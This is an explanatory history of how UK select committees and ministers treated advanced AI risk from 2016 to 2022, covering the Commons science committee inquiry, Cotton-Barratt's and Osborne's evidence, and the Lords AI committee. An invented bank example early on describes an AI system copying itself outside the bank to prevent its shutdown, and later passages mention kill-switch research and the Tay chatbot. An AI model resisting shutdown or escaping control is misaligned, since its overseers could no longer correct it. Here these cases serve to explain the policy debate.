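# UK Parliament and government attention to advanced AI risk, 2016 to 2022

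## What was at issue and how British policy on it was made

Artificial intelligence (AI) became a regular subject of British politics between 2016 and 2022. Select committees in both Houses of Parliament held inquiries into it, and ministers set up new bodies to advise on it and published a national strategy. Most of this work concerned economic growth, skills and the ethics of systems already in use. A few witnesses, peers, MPs and officials raised the possibility that people might one day build AI systems far more capable than existing ones and fail to control them, with catastrophic results. This danger, advanced AI risk, moved close to the centre of British AI policy in 2023, when the government hosted an international summit on AI safety. To judge how far the earlier years prepared for that change, readers need to know what the danger is supposed to be and how much it means in Britain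 when somebody raises a danger in an official document.

### The danger and its vocabulary

In 2016 every working AI system was narrow. AlphaGo, a program from the London laboratory Google DeepMind, beat the champion Lee Sedol at the board game Go that March, but it could do nothing else. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) would be AI able to do nearly all the intellectual work that people can do. *Robotics and artificial intelligence* (2016), a report by the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee, said that nobody had yet developed it. Experts disagreed about when anyone would, or whether it was possible. Superintelligence would be AI that greatly exceeds human ability in nearly every field. Some researchers think that AGI would lead to superintelligence quickly, because a machine that could do nearly all intellectual work could also do the work of improving AI. Others expect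 a long gap between the two, or doubt that either will arrive.

Alignment means making an AI system pursue what people intend. This is difficult because developers of modern systems use machine learning, in which an algorithm finds a program's rules in a mass of training data, instead of writing the rules themselves. They adjust the system until its results score well on some measure, but the measure rarely captures everything they want, so a system can score well and still pursue something nobody wanted. Such a system is called misaligned, or non-aligned. Misalignment is a nuisance in a weak system, but if a system could plan better than its overseers, they might be unable to correct it.

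An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. A disaster that killed hundreds of millions of people would not qualify if humanity later recovered. Longtermism is the view that improving the long-run future, partly by reducing existential risk, is a key moral priority. Longtermists count the generations who would never live as part of the loss from an existential catastrophe. People who don't share this view can still worry about advanced AI, since a catastrophe of that size would also kill people who are alive now.

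An invented example shows how this worry differs from more familiar ones. A bank trains a program on its past lending decisions to score credit applicants. Its staff used to be harsher on people from certain districts, and the program reproduces that pattern. The harm is already happening. An auditor can compare refusal rates between districts, discrimination law applies, and the bank can retrain the program or switch it off. Now suppose that decades later the bank hands its whole business to a system that plans, writes software and moves money better than any of its staff, and tells it to raise profits. The system cannot earn profits once it is shut down, so a plan that prevents a shutdown scores better than one that permits it, and the system copies itself to computers outside the bank. Nobody has yet been harmed by such a system, no auditor has data on it, and the bank can no longer solve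 the problem by switching it off.

By 2016 the press had covered both harm that AI had already done and precautions against behaviour that might appear later. In 2015 it reported that Google's photo app had labelled pictures of black people as gorillas. Ansgar Koene and Yohko Hatada of the University of Nottingham told the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee that all data-driven systems are susceptible to bias from factors such as the choice of training data. In June 2016 the BBC reported that DeepMind was working with academics at Oxford on a "kill switch", code that would let people interrupt an AI system repeatedly without the system learning to avoid the interruptions.

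The two concerns overlap. Better methods for testing whether a learning system does what its makers intended would help with both, and British documents often put them under one heading. The MPs opened their pages on "Safety and Control" with the problem of verifying that a system functions correctly, which matters for a driverless car as much as for AGI. The word "safety" in a document from these years therefore does not by itself show concern about advanced AI risk.

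### How Parliament takes up a subject

A select committee is a cross-party group of MPs, peers or both that Parliament assigns to monitor a department or investigate an issue. Only backbenchers may sit on one, which excludes ministers and others on the government payroll. In the Commons, each government department has its own committee of up to 11 members, and other committees work across departments. Lords committees cover subjects instead of departments, according to the UK Parliament's *Select Committees*, and the Lords also appoint special inquiry committees to investigate one current issue within a year.

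Select committee inquiries have no fixed template, but *Select committees*, a think tank explainer from the Institute for Government, describes the usual course. The committee publishes terms of reference and invites written evidence. Academics, think tanks, companies, lobby groups and private individuals send it in, and the committee asks some of them to answer questions at a hearing. Its members then agree a report with conclusions and recommendations. The chair normally tries to get every member to endorse it, because a unanimous report carries more weight across parties. The government has undertaken to reply within about two months but often takes longer. Members may afterwards try to have the report debated in their House.

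Committees can send for "persons, papers and records", but they cannot compel ministers, or in nearly all cases other MPs and peers, to attend. People generally accept that committees have no real means of enforcing a summons on anyone else either, so they rely on goodwill and the embarrassment of a refusal. The government must respond to a committee's recommendations but need not adopt them. A general election can also cut a committee's work short, because Commons committees cease to exist when Parliament dissolves. Britain held general elections in 2017 and 2019.

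The same warning can have very different standing within a single inquiry. A witness may give it in a written submission, which almost anyone can send. The committee may quote the witness without taking a side, adopt the view as its own conclusion, or turn it into a recommendation. In its reply, the government may accept the recommendation, reject it, or describe something it was already doing.

All-party parliamentary groups (APPGs) are informal groups of MPs and peers with a shared interest, and they have none of the standing of select committees. The Parliamentary Commissioner for Standards' *Guide to the Rules on All-Party Parliamentary Groups* (2015, slightly revised in 2017) required each group to admit any member of either House, to elect at least four officers, including one from the governing party and one from the main opposition, and to meet at least twice a year. A formal meeting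 needed at least five parliamentarians. An outside organisation could run a group's secretariat and pay for its work, provided that the group registered any support worth more than £1,500 a year from one source. Each report had to state on its cover that it was not an official publication of either House.

APPGs hold what they call inquiries, but these carry less weight than official ones, as Lancaster University's *Work with All-Party Parliamentary Groups (APPGs)* warns academics who think of contributing. The House of Commons Committee on Standards' *All-Party Parliamentary Groups* (2023) credited APPGs with giving access to people whom the political system might otherwise exclude, and with developing ideas that later influence ministers. It also repeated a warning from the year before that commercial interests could in effect buy access through APPGs, which might become "the next great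 parliamentary scandal". An APPG was an easy way to bring a subject as far from daily politics as AI catastrophe into Parliament, but an APPG report is good evidence only of what a handful of parliamentarians and their outside supporters thought.

### Strategies, white papers and laws

*Publications*, the guidance for civil servants who put documents on the government's website, defines a "policy paper" as any publication that explains the government's position on something, including action plans, strategies and white papers. A strategy sets out ministers' aims for a field and usually lists what departments will do about them. The UK Parliament's *White Papers* defines a white paper as a policy document with proposals for future laws, sometimes with a draft bill attached. The National Archives' *Types of parliamentary paper* defines white papers more loosely, as "major policy proposals".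 Ministers formally present white papers to Parliament as Command Papers, a numbered series that also includes major strategies and replies to select committees.

That formality shows that ministers consider a document important, but it does not bind anyone to carry it out. In 1969, for example, Harold Wilson's government published a white paper with plans to make trade unions hold a ballot before a strike, but Parliament never passed them into law. A strategy is even easier to drop, because a new minister can replace it or stop referring to it.

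Laws differ from policies. Once Parliament passes an Act and the monarch assents, courts can enforce it, and a regulator with a statutory power can use that power against a company that objects. Alison L. Young writes that "Policies are not law" in *R (A) v Secretary of State for the Home Department*, a commentary on a court case published by the UK Constitutional Law Association. She adds that a policy can create legitimate expectations, and that a person within its scope may be entitled to have a public body apply it to them. This can protect an applicant covered by a published immigration policy, for example, but it would hardly help with a passage about a danger to humanity at large, because no particular applicant could ask a court to apply it.

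### Britain in early 2016

When the period opened, the government's interest in AI came mainly under another label. "Robotics and autonomous systems" was one of the "Eight Great Technologies", fields in which ministers expected Britain to lead the world. David Willetts, the science minister in the coalition government, set out the list in a pamphlet, Willetts's *Eight Great Technologies*:

- big data and energy-efficient computing
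- satellites and commercial uses of space
- robotics and autonomous systems
- life sciences, genomics and synthetic biology
- regenerative medicine
- agricultural science
- advanced materials and nanotechnology
- energy and its storage

Sources differ on the date of the list. The MPs' report gives 2013, but the Science and Technology Committee's *Robotics and artificial intelligence inquiry* page gives 2012, and the University of Bristol's *Robotics set to ‘revolutionise the UK economy in the next 20 years’* described robotics as one of eight government "future technologies" after a visit by Willetts in November 2012. The government seems to have chosen the technologies in 2012 and adopted the slogan shortly afterwards.

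In *£600 million funding boost for science and research* the government announced funding for technologies on the list, including £189 million for big data and £35 million for robotics and autonomous systems, the latter about 6% of the £600 million. The purpose was economic, and Willetts presented the list as part of the government's industrial strategy in *Eight great technologies*, a speech with the same title as the pamphlet. An autonomous system can adapt to situations that its designers did not foresee, unlike a factory machine that repeats a fixed sequence. Willetts found this exciting. *Robotics Horizon*, a survey of British robotics, quotes him in 2013 on "Robots acting independently of human control", a phrase that a researcher worried about advanced AI could have used to describe the problem. He said these robots would revolutionise the economy and society within 20 years.

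The government had no official strategy for the field. A group of academics and industrialists, supported by the public innovation agency Innovate UK, wrote a strategy, *RAS 2020*, in 2014. Its main institutional proposal was a leadership council to oversee the work. But a director of Innovate UK told the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee that it was "not an official Government strategy", and Rob Buckingham, one of its co-authors, said the government had neither requested nor paid for it.

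The government never set up the leadership council. In March 2015 Greg Clark, then the responsible minister, had written that the government agreed with the proposal and had already asked officials to establish the council. An election followed two months later, and Buckingham attributed the council's absence to "a change of Government and a slight change of direction". When MPs asked for an explanation, the government answered that things had moved on, and pointed to a meeting of senior officials from across departments and a "RAS lead" in the business department, neither of which was a unit for AI. The MPs began their inquiry in 2016 because the government could not supply a short statement of the evidence behind its AI policy when the committee requested one.

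### Four measures of attention

The leadership council is a warning against taking official words at face value, and it concerned robots and growth, a cause that ministers liked. For advanced AI risk it helps to ask separately about four things:

1. **A mention.** Someone writes or speaks of the danger in an official text, such as a transcript, a committee report or a strategy.
2. **A stated commitment.** Ministers or officials say publicly that they will do something about it.
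3. **Staff or money.** The government assigns people or funds to the danger itself. Spending on AI in general does not count, so the £35 million for robotics would not.
4. **A legal duty or power.** Parliament obliges somebody to act on the danger or gives somebody the authority to, for instance by letting a regulator inspect an AI system or stop its release.

These measures do not have to come in order. Robotics received its £35 million before anyone had written a strategy for it, and an official can start work on a problem that no minister has mentioned in public. But each measure demands more of the government than a mention does, whether that means risking its reputation on a promise, paying salaries and grants, or using parliamentary time and arguing with industry.

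A government can mention a risk while committing almost nothing to it. In a long strategy that many departments have to clear, one sentence on a remote danger may be there because an official fought for it or because nobody bothered to remove it, and a reader usually cannot tell which. A select committee's mention is even further from action, because the committee cannot assign budgets or make policy. Several select committees plainly raised their public profile between 2010 and 2015, but the Institute for Government's *Select committees under scrutiny* found it less clear that they had gained any more influence on government.

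Still, a mention shows that the idea had reached the people who drafted or approved the text, and it gives a later MP or official something to quote to ministers. The absence of a mention is harder to interpret. Part of the government's disaster planning is classified, so officials may have considered AI catastrophe without mentioning it publicly.

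## The Commons science committee's inquiry into robotics and AI, 2016

The House of Commons Science and Technology Committee launched its inquiry in March 2016, after the government failed to supply a short statement of evidence on AI policy. The committee received 67 written submissions, questioned 12 witnesses at two hearings, and sent three members to DeepMind's offices in King's Cross.

The committee invited evidence on four subjects: jobs and skills, the opportunities that Britain was or wasn't taking, research funding, and "social, legal and ethical issues". The terms did not mention advanced AI risk, though the last subject was broad enough to include it.

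No minister gave oral evidence, but the government contributed in writing. Its first submission listed the experts and institutions discussing the effects of robotics on the economy, but did not include the government among them. The MPs noticed this and asked what the government's role was. Officials answered that it had "a role to play in managing and mitigating any risks that might arise", and that it would keep working with bodies such as the Government Office for Science. This was a commitment of a sort, but it did not name any specific risk from AI.

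### Science fiction in the committee room

Nicola Blackwood, the Conservative MP who chaired the committee, raised advanced AI risk in the first question of the first hearing, on 24 May. She told the witnesses that views of the future diverged, according to the transcript, the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2016). The entrepreneur Elon Musk, she said, had likened the development of AI to "summoning the demon" and thought it probably the biggest threat facing the world, while others thought general AI was decades away. These views are compatible, since a danger can be both grave and decades away, but for much of the hearing witnesses treated the long timescale as a reason not to worry.

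Nick Jennings represented the Royal Society's working group on machine learning and had recently been a government chief scientific adviser. He replied that narrow AI was already routine in phones and on Facebook, but that more general AI, the kind seen in films, was "an extremely long way away".

Jim Dowd, a Labour MP, asked whether people feared the creation of an entity that nobody could control. Philip Nelson, the chair of Research Councils UK, found the fear understandable and pointed to trials of driverless cars in California, which had fewer accidents than ordinary cars. Graham Stringer, also Labour, apologised before asking what he called the "Terminator" question, which was whether there was any danger, "even in the middle distance", of AI getting out of control like the weapons system in that film. Rob Buckingham, who co-wrote the robotics strategy, thought it unwise to deny that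 life might change a great deal over a very long time, but he warned that too much science fiction would distract MPs from jobs and growth. Jennings said that nobody in the room "would be troubled by that during their lifetime". When Stringer pointed out that the witnesses weren't ruling it out further in the future, Nelson said that if people used the technology well and regulated it properly, "those scenarios are headed off right away".

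Nelson's reassurance is hard to reconcile with what he and Jennings had said a few minutes earlier. Dowd had asked how anyone could be sure that a system that learns and adapts was learning what its makers intended. Jennings answered that there was no general method for this and that basic research was needed, and Nelson agreed that it was "a fundamental problem in science". A regulator can enforce a standard of control only if somebody knows how to meet it, so that research would have to succeed first.

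The film references continued with *Star Trek*, *Demolition Man* and *Captain America*, and Blackwood closed the first panel by drawing the discussion back "from the apocalyptic abyss". The films let MPs raise a subject that plainly embarrassed them a little. They also made it easier for witnesses to avoid the underlying problem, because dismissing a film is simpler than explaining why the problem doesn't matter.

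### Owen Cotton-Barratt's evidence

Owen Cotton-Barratt was a research fellow at the Future of Humanity Institute, an Oxford research centre concerned with humanity's long-term prospects. He listened to the first panel, then gave evidence beside Richard Moyes of Article 36, a campaign group concerned with autonomous weapons. Blackwood asked them how close the world was to intelligent general-purpose machines.

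Cotton-Barratt said it was extremely hard to be confident, then cited several surveys of people who work on AI. The average expert surveyed gave AI a 50% chance of reaching human level in almost all domains by some date between 2040 and 2050, and perhaps a 10% chance of doing so within the 2020s. He added that these experts might be optimistic because they had chosen to work in the field, but that they also knew the technology better than outsiders.

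Somebody aged 40 in the room that day would be between 64 and 74 at the even-odds date. The surveys therefore put human-level AI, the precondition for the danger, well within an ordinary lifetime, while Jennings had given the impression that it lay outside one. The two don't flatly contradict each other, because Jennings was speaking of machines out of control, and AI could reach human level without that happening. None of the MPs asked how to reconcile them. Blackwood repeated the 10% figure to Moyes, who said that general intelligence wasn't his area.

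Cotton-Barratt used these odds to argue for early research. He thought human-level AI could transform society, for good or ill, so it deserved attention even if it was decades away. When Blackwood asked whether it was too early to work on checking such systems, Cotton-Barratt conceded that it would be for most technologies, because researchers learn faster once they have something to examine. He thought this technology was an exception only because its effects might be so extreme. He wanted legislators writing rules for the systems of the next few years to ask whether those rules would still work if the systems became much more powerful, since arrangements tend to stick once made. He did not want them to settle the long-term questions yet.

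Late in the session Chris Green, a Conservative MP, said that in years to come people would want "value alignment" between a system and their moral codes, and asked how anyone would design it. Cotton-Barratt told him that many of those concerned about the long-term effects of AI were researching this. He said that once systems were too powerful for people to understand and monitor everything they did, people would still want the systems' actions to be "aligned with our interests". He added that the work was at an early stage and that researchers were still dividing the problem into smaller questions. Green then said that computer scientists and social scientists should work together, and Cotton-Barratt agreed.

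Cotton-Barratt suggested that ministers keep the longer term in mind when they legislated, and that they support research, either in universities or inside government. He did not ask for a ban or a regulator. He said that making machines act in line with human interests might turn out to be easy or hard ("Some reasonable people think both"), and that the government shouldn't assume it would be easy. When Matt Warman, another Conservative, asked whether AI needed its own ethics council, Cotton-Barratt answered that the council then planned for data science was about right for the moment, and that the question might need another look in a few years.

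### Michael Osborne and the hearing of 28 June

At the second hearing (House of Commons Science and Technology Committee, *Oral evidence*, 2016), the MPs heard from Michael Osborne, an associate professor of machine learning at Oxford who would testify to the committee again in 2023. In 2016 he spoke mostly about jobs. He and Carl Benedikt Frey had estimated that 35% of British jobs were at high risk of automation within 10 to 20 years. He told the MPs that algorithms had begun to do mental work, such as that of junior lawyers and accountants, as well as manual work, and that new jobs might pay less than the ones they replaced.

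He was sceptical about general-purpose AI and called it "a very distant prospect". He argued that recent progress had come less from fundamental advances than from finding narrow tasks for existing techniques and collecting enough data for them. Translation, for example, had long looked too complex to automate, until researchers assembled enormous collections of human-translated text.

Tania Mathias, a Conservative MP, asked Osborne how anyone could verify that a system which planned and learned was still working as intended, and called this "the Hollywood question". Osborne rejected that label. He said the question was critical for his field, which had concentrated on slightly better scores at well-defined tasks and treated the interpretation of its algorithms as secondary. He expected that verification would become possible, but he described himself as a critic of deep learning, the technique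 behind the most striking recent results, because he thought it was harder to check than other techniques. He had this concern even though he thought general AI was remote.

Mathias then asked whether it was possible to build intelligence "aligned with human values". Osborne replied that the difficulty was "understanding what human values are". He said machine learning had advanced by isolating problems with a clear right and wrong, and he found it much harder to imagine an algorithm that understood everything a person wants. This was a concise explanation of why alignment is difficult, from a witness with no stake in the case for concern about long-term risk.

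Later that afternoon, Dowd questioned Dave Coplin of Microsoft about Tay, a chatbot that learned from the people who talked to it. Users taught it to produce "terrible, awful things", and it lasted 16 hours. Microsoft had a very similar chatbot in China, which had held over 40 million conversations without users once bullying it into misbehaviour, but that record had given the company little insight into how a different public would behave. Coplin admitted that the company had been too naive. The stakes were small, but Tay gave MPs a clear example of a system that learned by repetition, as designed, and still produced results its designers did not want.

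Nine MPs attended at least one of the two hearings, and five of them (Blackwood, Dowd, Stringer, Green and Mathias) asked about general AI, machines beyond human control, or machines that share human values.

### The joint submission and the Warnock model

Cotton-Barratt's institute had also submitted written evidence (ROB0052) jointly with the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge, the Global Priorities Project and the Future of Life Institute. Their proposal was more ambitious than anything he asked for in person. According to the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee's summary, the four organisations argued that Britain would best use its expertise through a "Warnock-Style" commission.

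The name refers to Mary Warnock, a philosopher who led an inquiry into the ethics of IVF in the early 1980s. IVF was new, people disagreed deeply about embryo research, and ministers needed principles before they could write a law. In 1990 Parliament passed an Act that set up an authority to license clinics and embryo research. Jennings had praised the same model at the May hearing and contrasted it with genetically modified crops, where in his view nobody had engaged the public early enough. Another organisation, Future Advocacy, made the same suggestion in its submission. The idea therefore had support from people who worried about advanced AI and from Jennings, a scientist who thought general AI was remote.

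The model suited the first group particularly well. Warnock's inquiry examined a technology before its most contentious uses were common, and it led to a body with legal powers. On the four measures of attention, that would be a route from a mention to a legal duty. The analogy is weak in one respect. Children conceived by IVF had already been born by the time of Warnock's inquiry, so its members could study an actual practice, whereas a commission on AGI would have had to reason about systems that did not exist.

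### The report of October 2016

The committee agreed its report on 13 September and published it on 12 October. Blackwood had left the chair in July, and Mathias presided over the meeting. Five members attended, among them Green, and the formal minutes record that they agreed all 99 paragraphs. Mathias and Green were the two MPs who had explicitly asked witnesses about alignment.

The MPs discussed general AI in a few sentences in paragraph 6. They noted the disagreement about whether and when it would arrive, then quoted an article by Stephen Hawking and three other scientists, who had written that to dismiss highly intelligent machines as science fiction "would be a mistake, and potentially our worst mistake ever". The MPs neither endorsed nor disputed this, and they did not explain what the mistake would be, so a reader could take it as a warning about catastrophe or about missed opportunities.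 The article's title, which mentions superintelligent machines, appears only in a footnote, and the next paragraph is about the difference between AI and robots.

The report's pages on safety are more substantial. Engineers can sometimes prove that a fixed program will never produce a particular bad outcome, or that it will eventually produce a required one. Jennings had told the MPs that such proofs were largely feasible for anyone willing to invest in the tools. But a system that keeps learning after its release is no longer the program the proof covered. A network of robotics researchers called verification of such systems "extremely challenging", the innovation agency Innovate UK saw no clear way to do it, and David Lane of Heriot-Watt University said that traditional methods could not be extended to them. The committee quoted all three, along with Osborne's complaint about his field's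 priorities.

The MPs cited two pieces of work from June 2016 as signs of progress. These were the "kill switch" from DeepMind and Oxford, and *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a paper by researchers at Google, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley on how to engineer systems that operate safely and reliably. The kill switch is an odd example of verification, because verification tests whether a system behaves as intended, whereas an interruption mechanism is for when it doesn't. The kill switch research addressed, on a small scale, the problem in the imaginary bank example, where a system gains by preventing its own shutdown. The MPs had included research on a central part of the control problem in their report, but they presented it as quality assurance and didn't connect it to the general AI discussed in paragraph 6.

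DeepMind seems to have raised safety with the MPs. Blackwood, Victoria Borwick and Warman visited the company on 6 June and met two of its founders, Mustafa Suleyman and Demis Hassabis. The committee's note of the visit has five headings: the history of game-playing programs, AlphaGo, health, ethics and safety. The safety section records that developers must take responsible measures to keep AI "within defined constraints", for example by enabling "safe exploration", which means letting a system try new actions without doing damage while it learns. The note does not mention AGI.

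Witnesses disagreed about governance. Innovate UK reported that researchers and companies wanted legal and ethical rules they could plan around, and Nelson suggested that AI might in time need something like the Civil Aviation Authority. Buckingham and the trade body techUK feared that rules made too early would stifle the industry. The chief executive of Nesta, an innovation foundation, had complained that it was "currently no-one's job to work out what needs to be done". The committee concluded that it was too soon for sector-wide regulation but that careful scrutiny of AI should begin at once. It listed verification, transparency, bias, accountability, privacy and safety as issues that needed monitoring. It did not explicitly list loss of control over far more capable systems, though "safety" could cover it.

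The committee's main proposal was a standing Commission on Artificial Intelligence at the Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for data science. Its members would include lawyers, philosophers, scientists, industry, campaign groups and the public. It would examine the implications of "recent and potential developments", establish principles, and advise the government on any regulation needed "on limits to [AI's] progression". The phrase about limits is the most far-reaching in the report. Read literally, it would have let the commission recommend that developers not build certain kinds of AI, and AGI would be an obvious candidate. However, the MPs gave no example, and "limits" may have meant only rules for driverless cars.

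The proposed commission also differed from Warnock's inquiry. It would have been permanent, which suits a technology that keeps changing. But the committee gave it no deadline and no path to legislation, and ministers could have ignored its advice.

Publicity for the report focused on skills and ethics. Wired-Gov's *Government thinking on AI and robotics needs reboot* (2016), which reproduces the committee's press notice, opens with the government's lack of a strategy for skills and for "social and ethical dilemmas". Mathias said that AI had some way to go before it resembled *Star Wars*, but UK Tech News (2016) also quoted her as saying that "science fiction is slowly becoming science fact".

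### Where Cotton-Barratt's evidence went

Cotton-Barratt was the only one of the 12 witnesses who worked on the long-term dangers of AI, so the committee's use of his evidence is a fair test of how far it considered those dangers. He appears in six places in the report, including one footnote.

| What he told the MPs | Place in the report |
|---|---|
| People don't really know how AlphaGo outplayed the best human player | Paragraph 43, on opaque decisions |
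| Developers should work towards "meaningful transparency" | Paragraph 45, with others who agreed |
| AI could improve health care but strain privacy | Paragraph 51, at some length |
| Powerful general AI deserves attention even if it is decades off | Paragraph 59, footnote only |
| Britain leads the world in research on these questions | Paragraph 65, and the conclusions |
| Researchers, ethicists, industry and ministries should all take part in governance | Paragraph 66, from his written evidence |
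| Even odds of human-level AI by 2040 to 2050, and perhaps 10% in the 2020s | None |
| Rules made now should hold up if systems become far more powerful | None |
| Aligning powerful systems with human interests is an unsolved problem | None |
| The government should support research on it and not assume that it is easy | None |

The committee kept his remarks about existing systems and left out most of what he had come to talk about. Even in the AlphaGo remark, he was repeating a point that Stephen Muggleton had made on the first panel.

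Two of the borrowings changed his meaning. He had said that the effects of "more general and powerful artificial intelligence" deserved attention even if it was decades away. The MPs cited that answer to support a different claim, that ethical and legal questions deserved attention now because AI was already spreading into one field after another. In the same answer he described a "small but growing research community looking into these questions", meaning the long-run effects of powerful AI, and called Britain world-leading in that research. The report took the questions to be about good governance of robotics and AI, and its conclusions described Britain as world-leading in "considering the implications of AI" in general. However, Blackwood had asked him about ethics and regulation broadly, and had said that the same principles applied to general and specific AI, so the drafters had some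 reason to read him that way.

The report also omits Jennings's view that general AI was extremely far off, and Osborne's scepticism. It cites Osborne on jobs and verification but leaves out the question Mathias asked him about human values. It is more likely that the MPs wrote up the four subjects they had started with, and that a dispute over dates gave them nothing to recommend, than that they suppressed an awkward subject. They could still have repeated Cotton-Barratt's request that ministers fund alignment research, which didn't depend on settling the dates and would have cost very little compared with the robotics institute they recommended.

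Advanced AI risk came up in two of the inquiry's transcripts, in the written evidence and, faintly, in the report itself, but the committee made no finding on it. A later MP or official could quote the transcripts, but couldn't say that a select committee had warned the government about AGI and asked for a response.

### The replies

The Alan Turing Institute, which would have housed the commission, wrote to the Science and Technology Committee about the proposal on 21 October, nine days after the report came out. The committee published the letter on 3 November. The government replied on 16 January 2017, just over three months after the report instead of the customary two. Parliament's website now files the reply under a successor committee, as the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *5th Special Report* (2017).

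The Royal Society (2017) responded the next day with statements from scientists working on related projects. Ottoline Leyser and Genevra Richardson, who led a study of data governance for the Royal Society and the British Academy, welcomed the government's "signal" that it would draw on expertise to find the best principles and the soundest regulation for technologies like AI. They did not mention a commission. The risk they described came from technologies that analyse huge amounts of sensitive data. Peter Donnelly, the chair of the working group that Jennings had represented, said its project was looking at the potential of machine learning over the next 5 to 10 years, a period that would end long before the dates in Cotton-Barratt's surveys.

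The committee's inquiry formally closed on 3 May 2017, when Parliament dissolved for a general election. The government later created the Office for AI, the AI Council and the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation.

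## The House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence, 2017 to 2020

Eight weeks after the Commons inquiry closed, the House of Lords began a much larger one. On 29 June 2017 it appointed a Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence to consider the "economic, ethical and social implications" of advances in the field. The Liberal Democrat peer Tim Clement-Jones chaired the committee, and its 12 other members included the sociologist Anthony Giddens, the film producer David Puttnam, the science writer Matt Ridley and the Bishop of Oxford. As a special inquiry committee, it had to finish within a year, and according to the UK Parliament it ceased to exist when it published its report.

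The House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence published *AI in the UK: ready, willing and able?* in 2018. The committee received 223 written submissions, more than three times as many as the MPs had, and heard 57 witnesses in 22 sessions between October and December 2017. Members also visited DeepMind, learned how to program a neural network, and met academics at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence in Cambridge who study the opportunities and risks of AI over the coming decades.

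The peers asked witnesses how AI affected everyday life, what opportunities and ethical issues it presented, how to engage the public, and what its "possible risks and implications" were. Witnesses could raise advanced AI risk in response to the question about risks, although it did not mention the subject.

### The witnesses

The House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence first took oral evidence from three professors (*Collated Oral Evidence Volume*, questions 1 to 8). Nick Bostrom directed the Future of Humanity Institute and had written *Superintelligence* (2014), a book about advanced AI risk. Wendy Hall, a computer scientist at Southampton, was about to publish a review for the government, written with Jérôme Pesenti, on how to grow the British AI industry. Michael Wooldridge was a computer scientist at Oxford.

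Wooldridge seems to have influenced the report most. He told the peers that AI-specific legislation was "not the right way to go" and that he would start from existing data protection law and ask what AI added to it. The committee came to a similar view on regulation and relied on his written evidence to assess progress towards general AI. Hall said she hoped peers would see the beginnings of a national strategy in her review, and they later cited her on health care as well. Bostrom was the obvious authority on superintelligence, but the committee did not cite him when it defined general AI or discussed public fears of superintelligent machines.

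It cited people who thought those fears unhelpful. Many AI researchers had complained that Hollywood and inaccurate journalism gave the public an unduly negative view of their work. John Naughton, who writes about technology and society, and Toby Walsh, an AI researcher, also argued that these depictions drew attention to remote threats such as superintelligence and away from more immediate problems.

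This argument is about attention, so it could be right even if superintelligence is dangerous. It needs evidence that people who worry about the distant problem do less about the near one, and the committee gave none. Some witnesses who complained about negative coverage also had an interest in calming the public, because they feared AI would meet the kind of hostility that genetically modified crops met in the 1990s. That explanation doesn't fit Walsh well, because he had campaigned against autonomous weapons.

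Other witnesses blamed the industry itself. Kathleen Richardson and Nika Mahnič said that scientists exaggerated AI's potential in order to win research grants. David Spiegelhalter, the president of the Royal Statistical Society, said that researchers were responsible for making sure the right stories reached the press.

Ridley gave another reason for scepticism at a hearing on cybersecurity on 28 November. He remembered "pretty blood-curdling presentations" from 10 or 15 years earlier about how viruses would soon make computing impossible. This had not happened, and he asked whether there was a lesson in that or whether he was being "Panglossian". Mark Briers of the Alan Turing Institute replied that government bodies deserved some credit for getting major industries to protect themselves. Ridley wondered whether the credit belonged to Apple, and Briers thought it was probably a bit of both.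 The prediction could have failed because the danger was exaggerated or because people took precautions, and Briers's answer suggests that precautions were at least part of the reason.

Researchers who studied advanced AI risk also wrote to the committee. Simon Beard prepared a submission from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge, with help from Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, Shahar Avin, Haydn Belfield and others. It began with the benefits of AI. The centre was one of the four organisations that had asked the MPs for a Warnock-style commission in 2016. The Future of Humanity Institute also sent evidence, as did the Leverhulme Centre, whose submission was written mainly by its director, Stephen Cave. The peers therefore had access to most of the British researchers working on the subject.

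### General AI in the report

The committee described artificial general intelligence as a machine that has, or convincingly simulates, "all of the intellectual capacities of a human being" and could surpass them. It used "artificial intelligence" to mean narrow systems unless it stated otherwise. It said that narrow systems had made the recent progress and were likely to affect people's lives most, while there had been "little to no progress" towards general AI. For the lack of progress, it cited only Wooldridge's written evidence.

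This definition was a major reason the report excluded advanced AI risk. It appears in the opening chapter, before any discussion of risk, and it limited each later chapter to machines that could do only particular tasks. Peers asked to advise on the economy and society had good reason to concentrate on systems that people were using, but the exclusion does not show that they examined advanced AI risk and found it unimportant.

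The peers went further in their summary, writing that many hopes and fears about AI were "out of kilter with reality". They said they had discussed a world without work and machines that far surpass human intelligence, but believed that the real opportunities and risks were "far more mundane, yet still pressing". This is the committee's main judgement on advanced AI risk, and it is stronger than anything the MPs had concluded in 2016, when they quoted Stephen Hawking's warning without taking a position on it.

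The committee was cautious because of the field's history. It recounted that researchers in the 1960s had promised to solve machine intelligence within a generation, and that James Lighthill, in an official review in 1973, had doubted that general-purpose AI was possible in the twentieth century, if at all. Interest had collapsed twice since then. The peers expected investment to last longer this time because companies were selling products that used AI, but thought the excitement was unlikely to continue indefinitely. They also wanted Britain to fund alternatives to deep learning.

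The Lords committee summarised the Commons report in a paragraph on digital skills, regulation and the proposed standing commission, but did not mention the report's passage on general AI. The MPs had given that passage so little prominence that a summary could reasonably leave it out, so the 2016 discussion of general AI was unlikely to carry over into the next inquiry.

### Misuse, malfunction and an arms race

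The chapter on mitigating risks covers legal liability, criminal misuse and autonomous weapons. The pages on misuse cite researchers who worried about advanced AI, but on nearer dangers. The Future of Humanity Institute told the peers that criminals could use AI to automate "spear phishing", in which an attacker writes a fraudulent email for one particular victim. Writing each email takes a person considerable time, so automation would let the attacker reach many more people. A footnote about the same kind of attack cites *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018), a report by 26 experts from that institute, Beard's centre, the AI company OpenAI and other organisations.

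Researchers at the Leverhulme Centre went further, suggesting that scientists should withhold about 1% of AI research on applications with a high risk of misuse, because publishing it would do more harm than good. Briers preferred "principles and guidelines" to fixed rules, and pointed out that 3D printing had produced both illegal guns and medical advances. The committee took a middle course, recommending that universities and research councils fund AI researchers only if they showed how others might misuse their work and how they would prevent it.

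This was the most practical recommendation from the long-term researchers' evidence, and a funder could have extended it to cover research on more capable systems. But it applied only to people who needed public grants. The committee had observed that private companies had taken over leadership in AI research from governments and universities, and companies that fund their own research are not bound by grant conditions.

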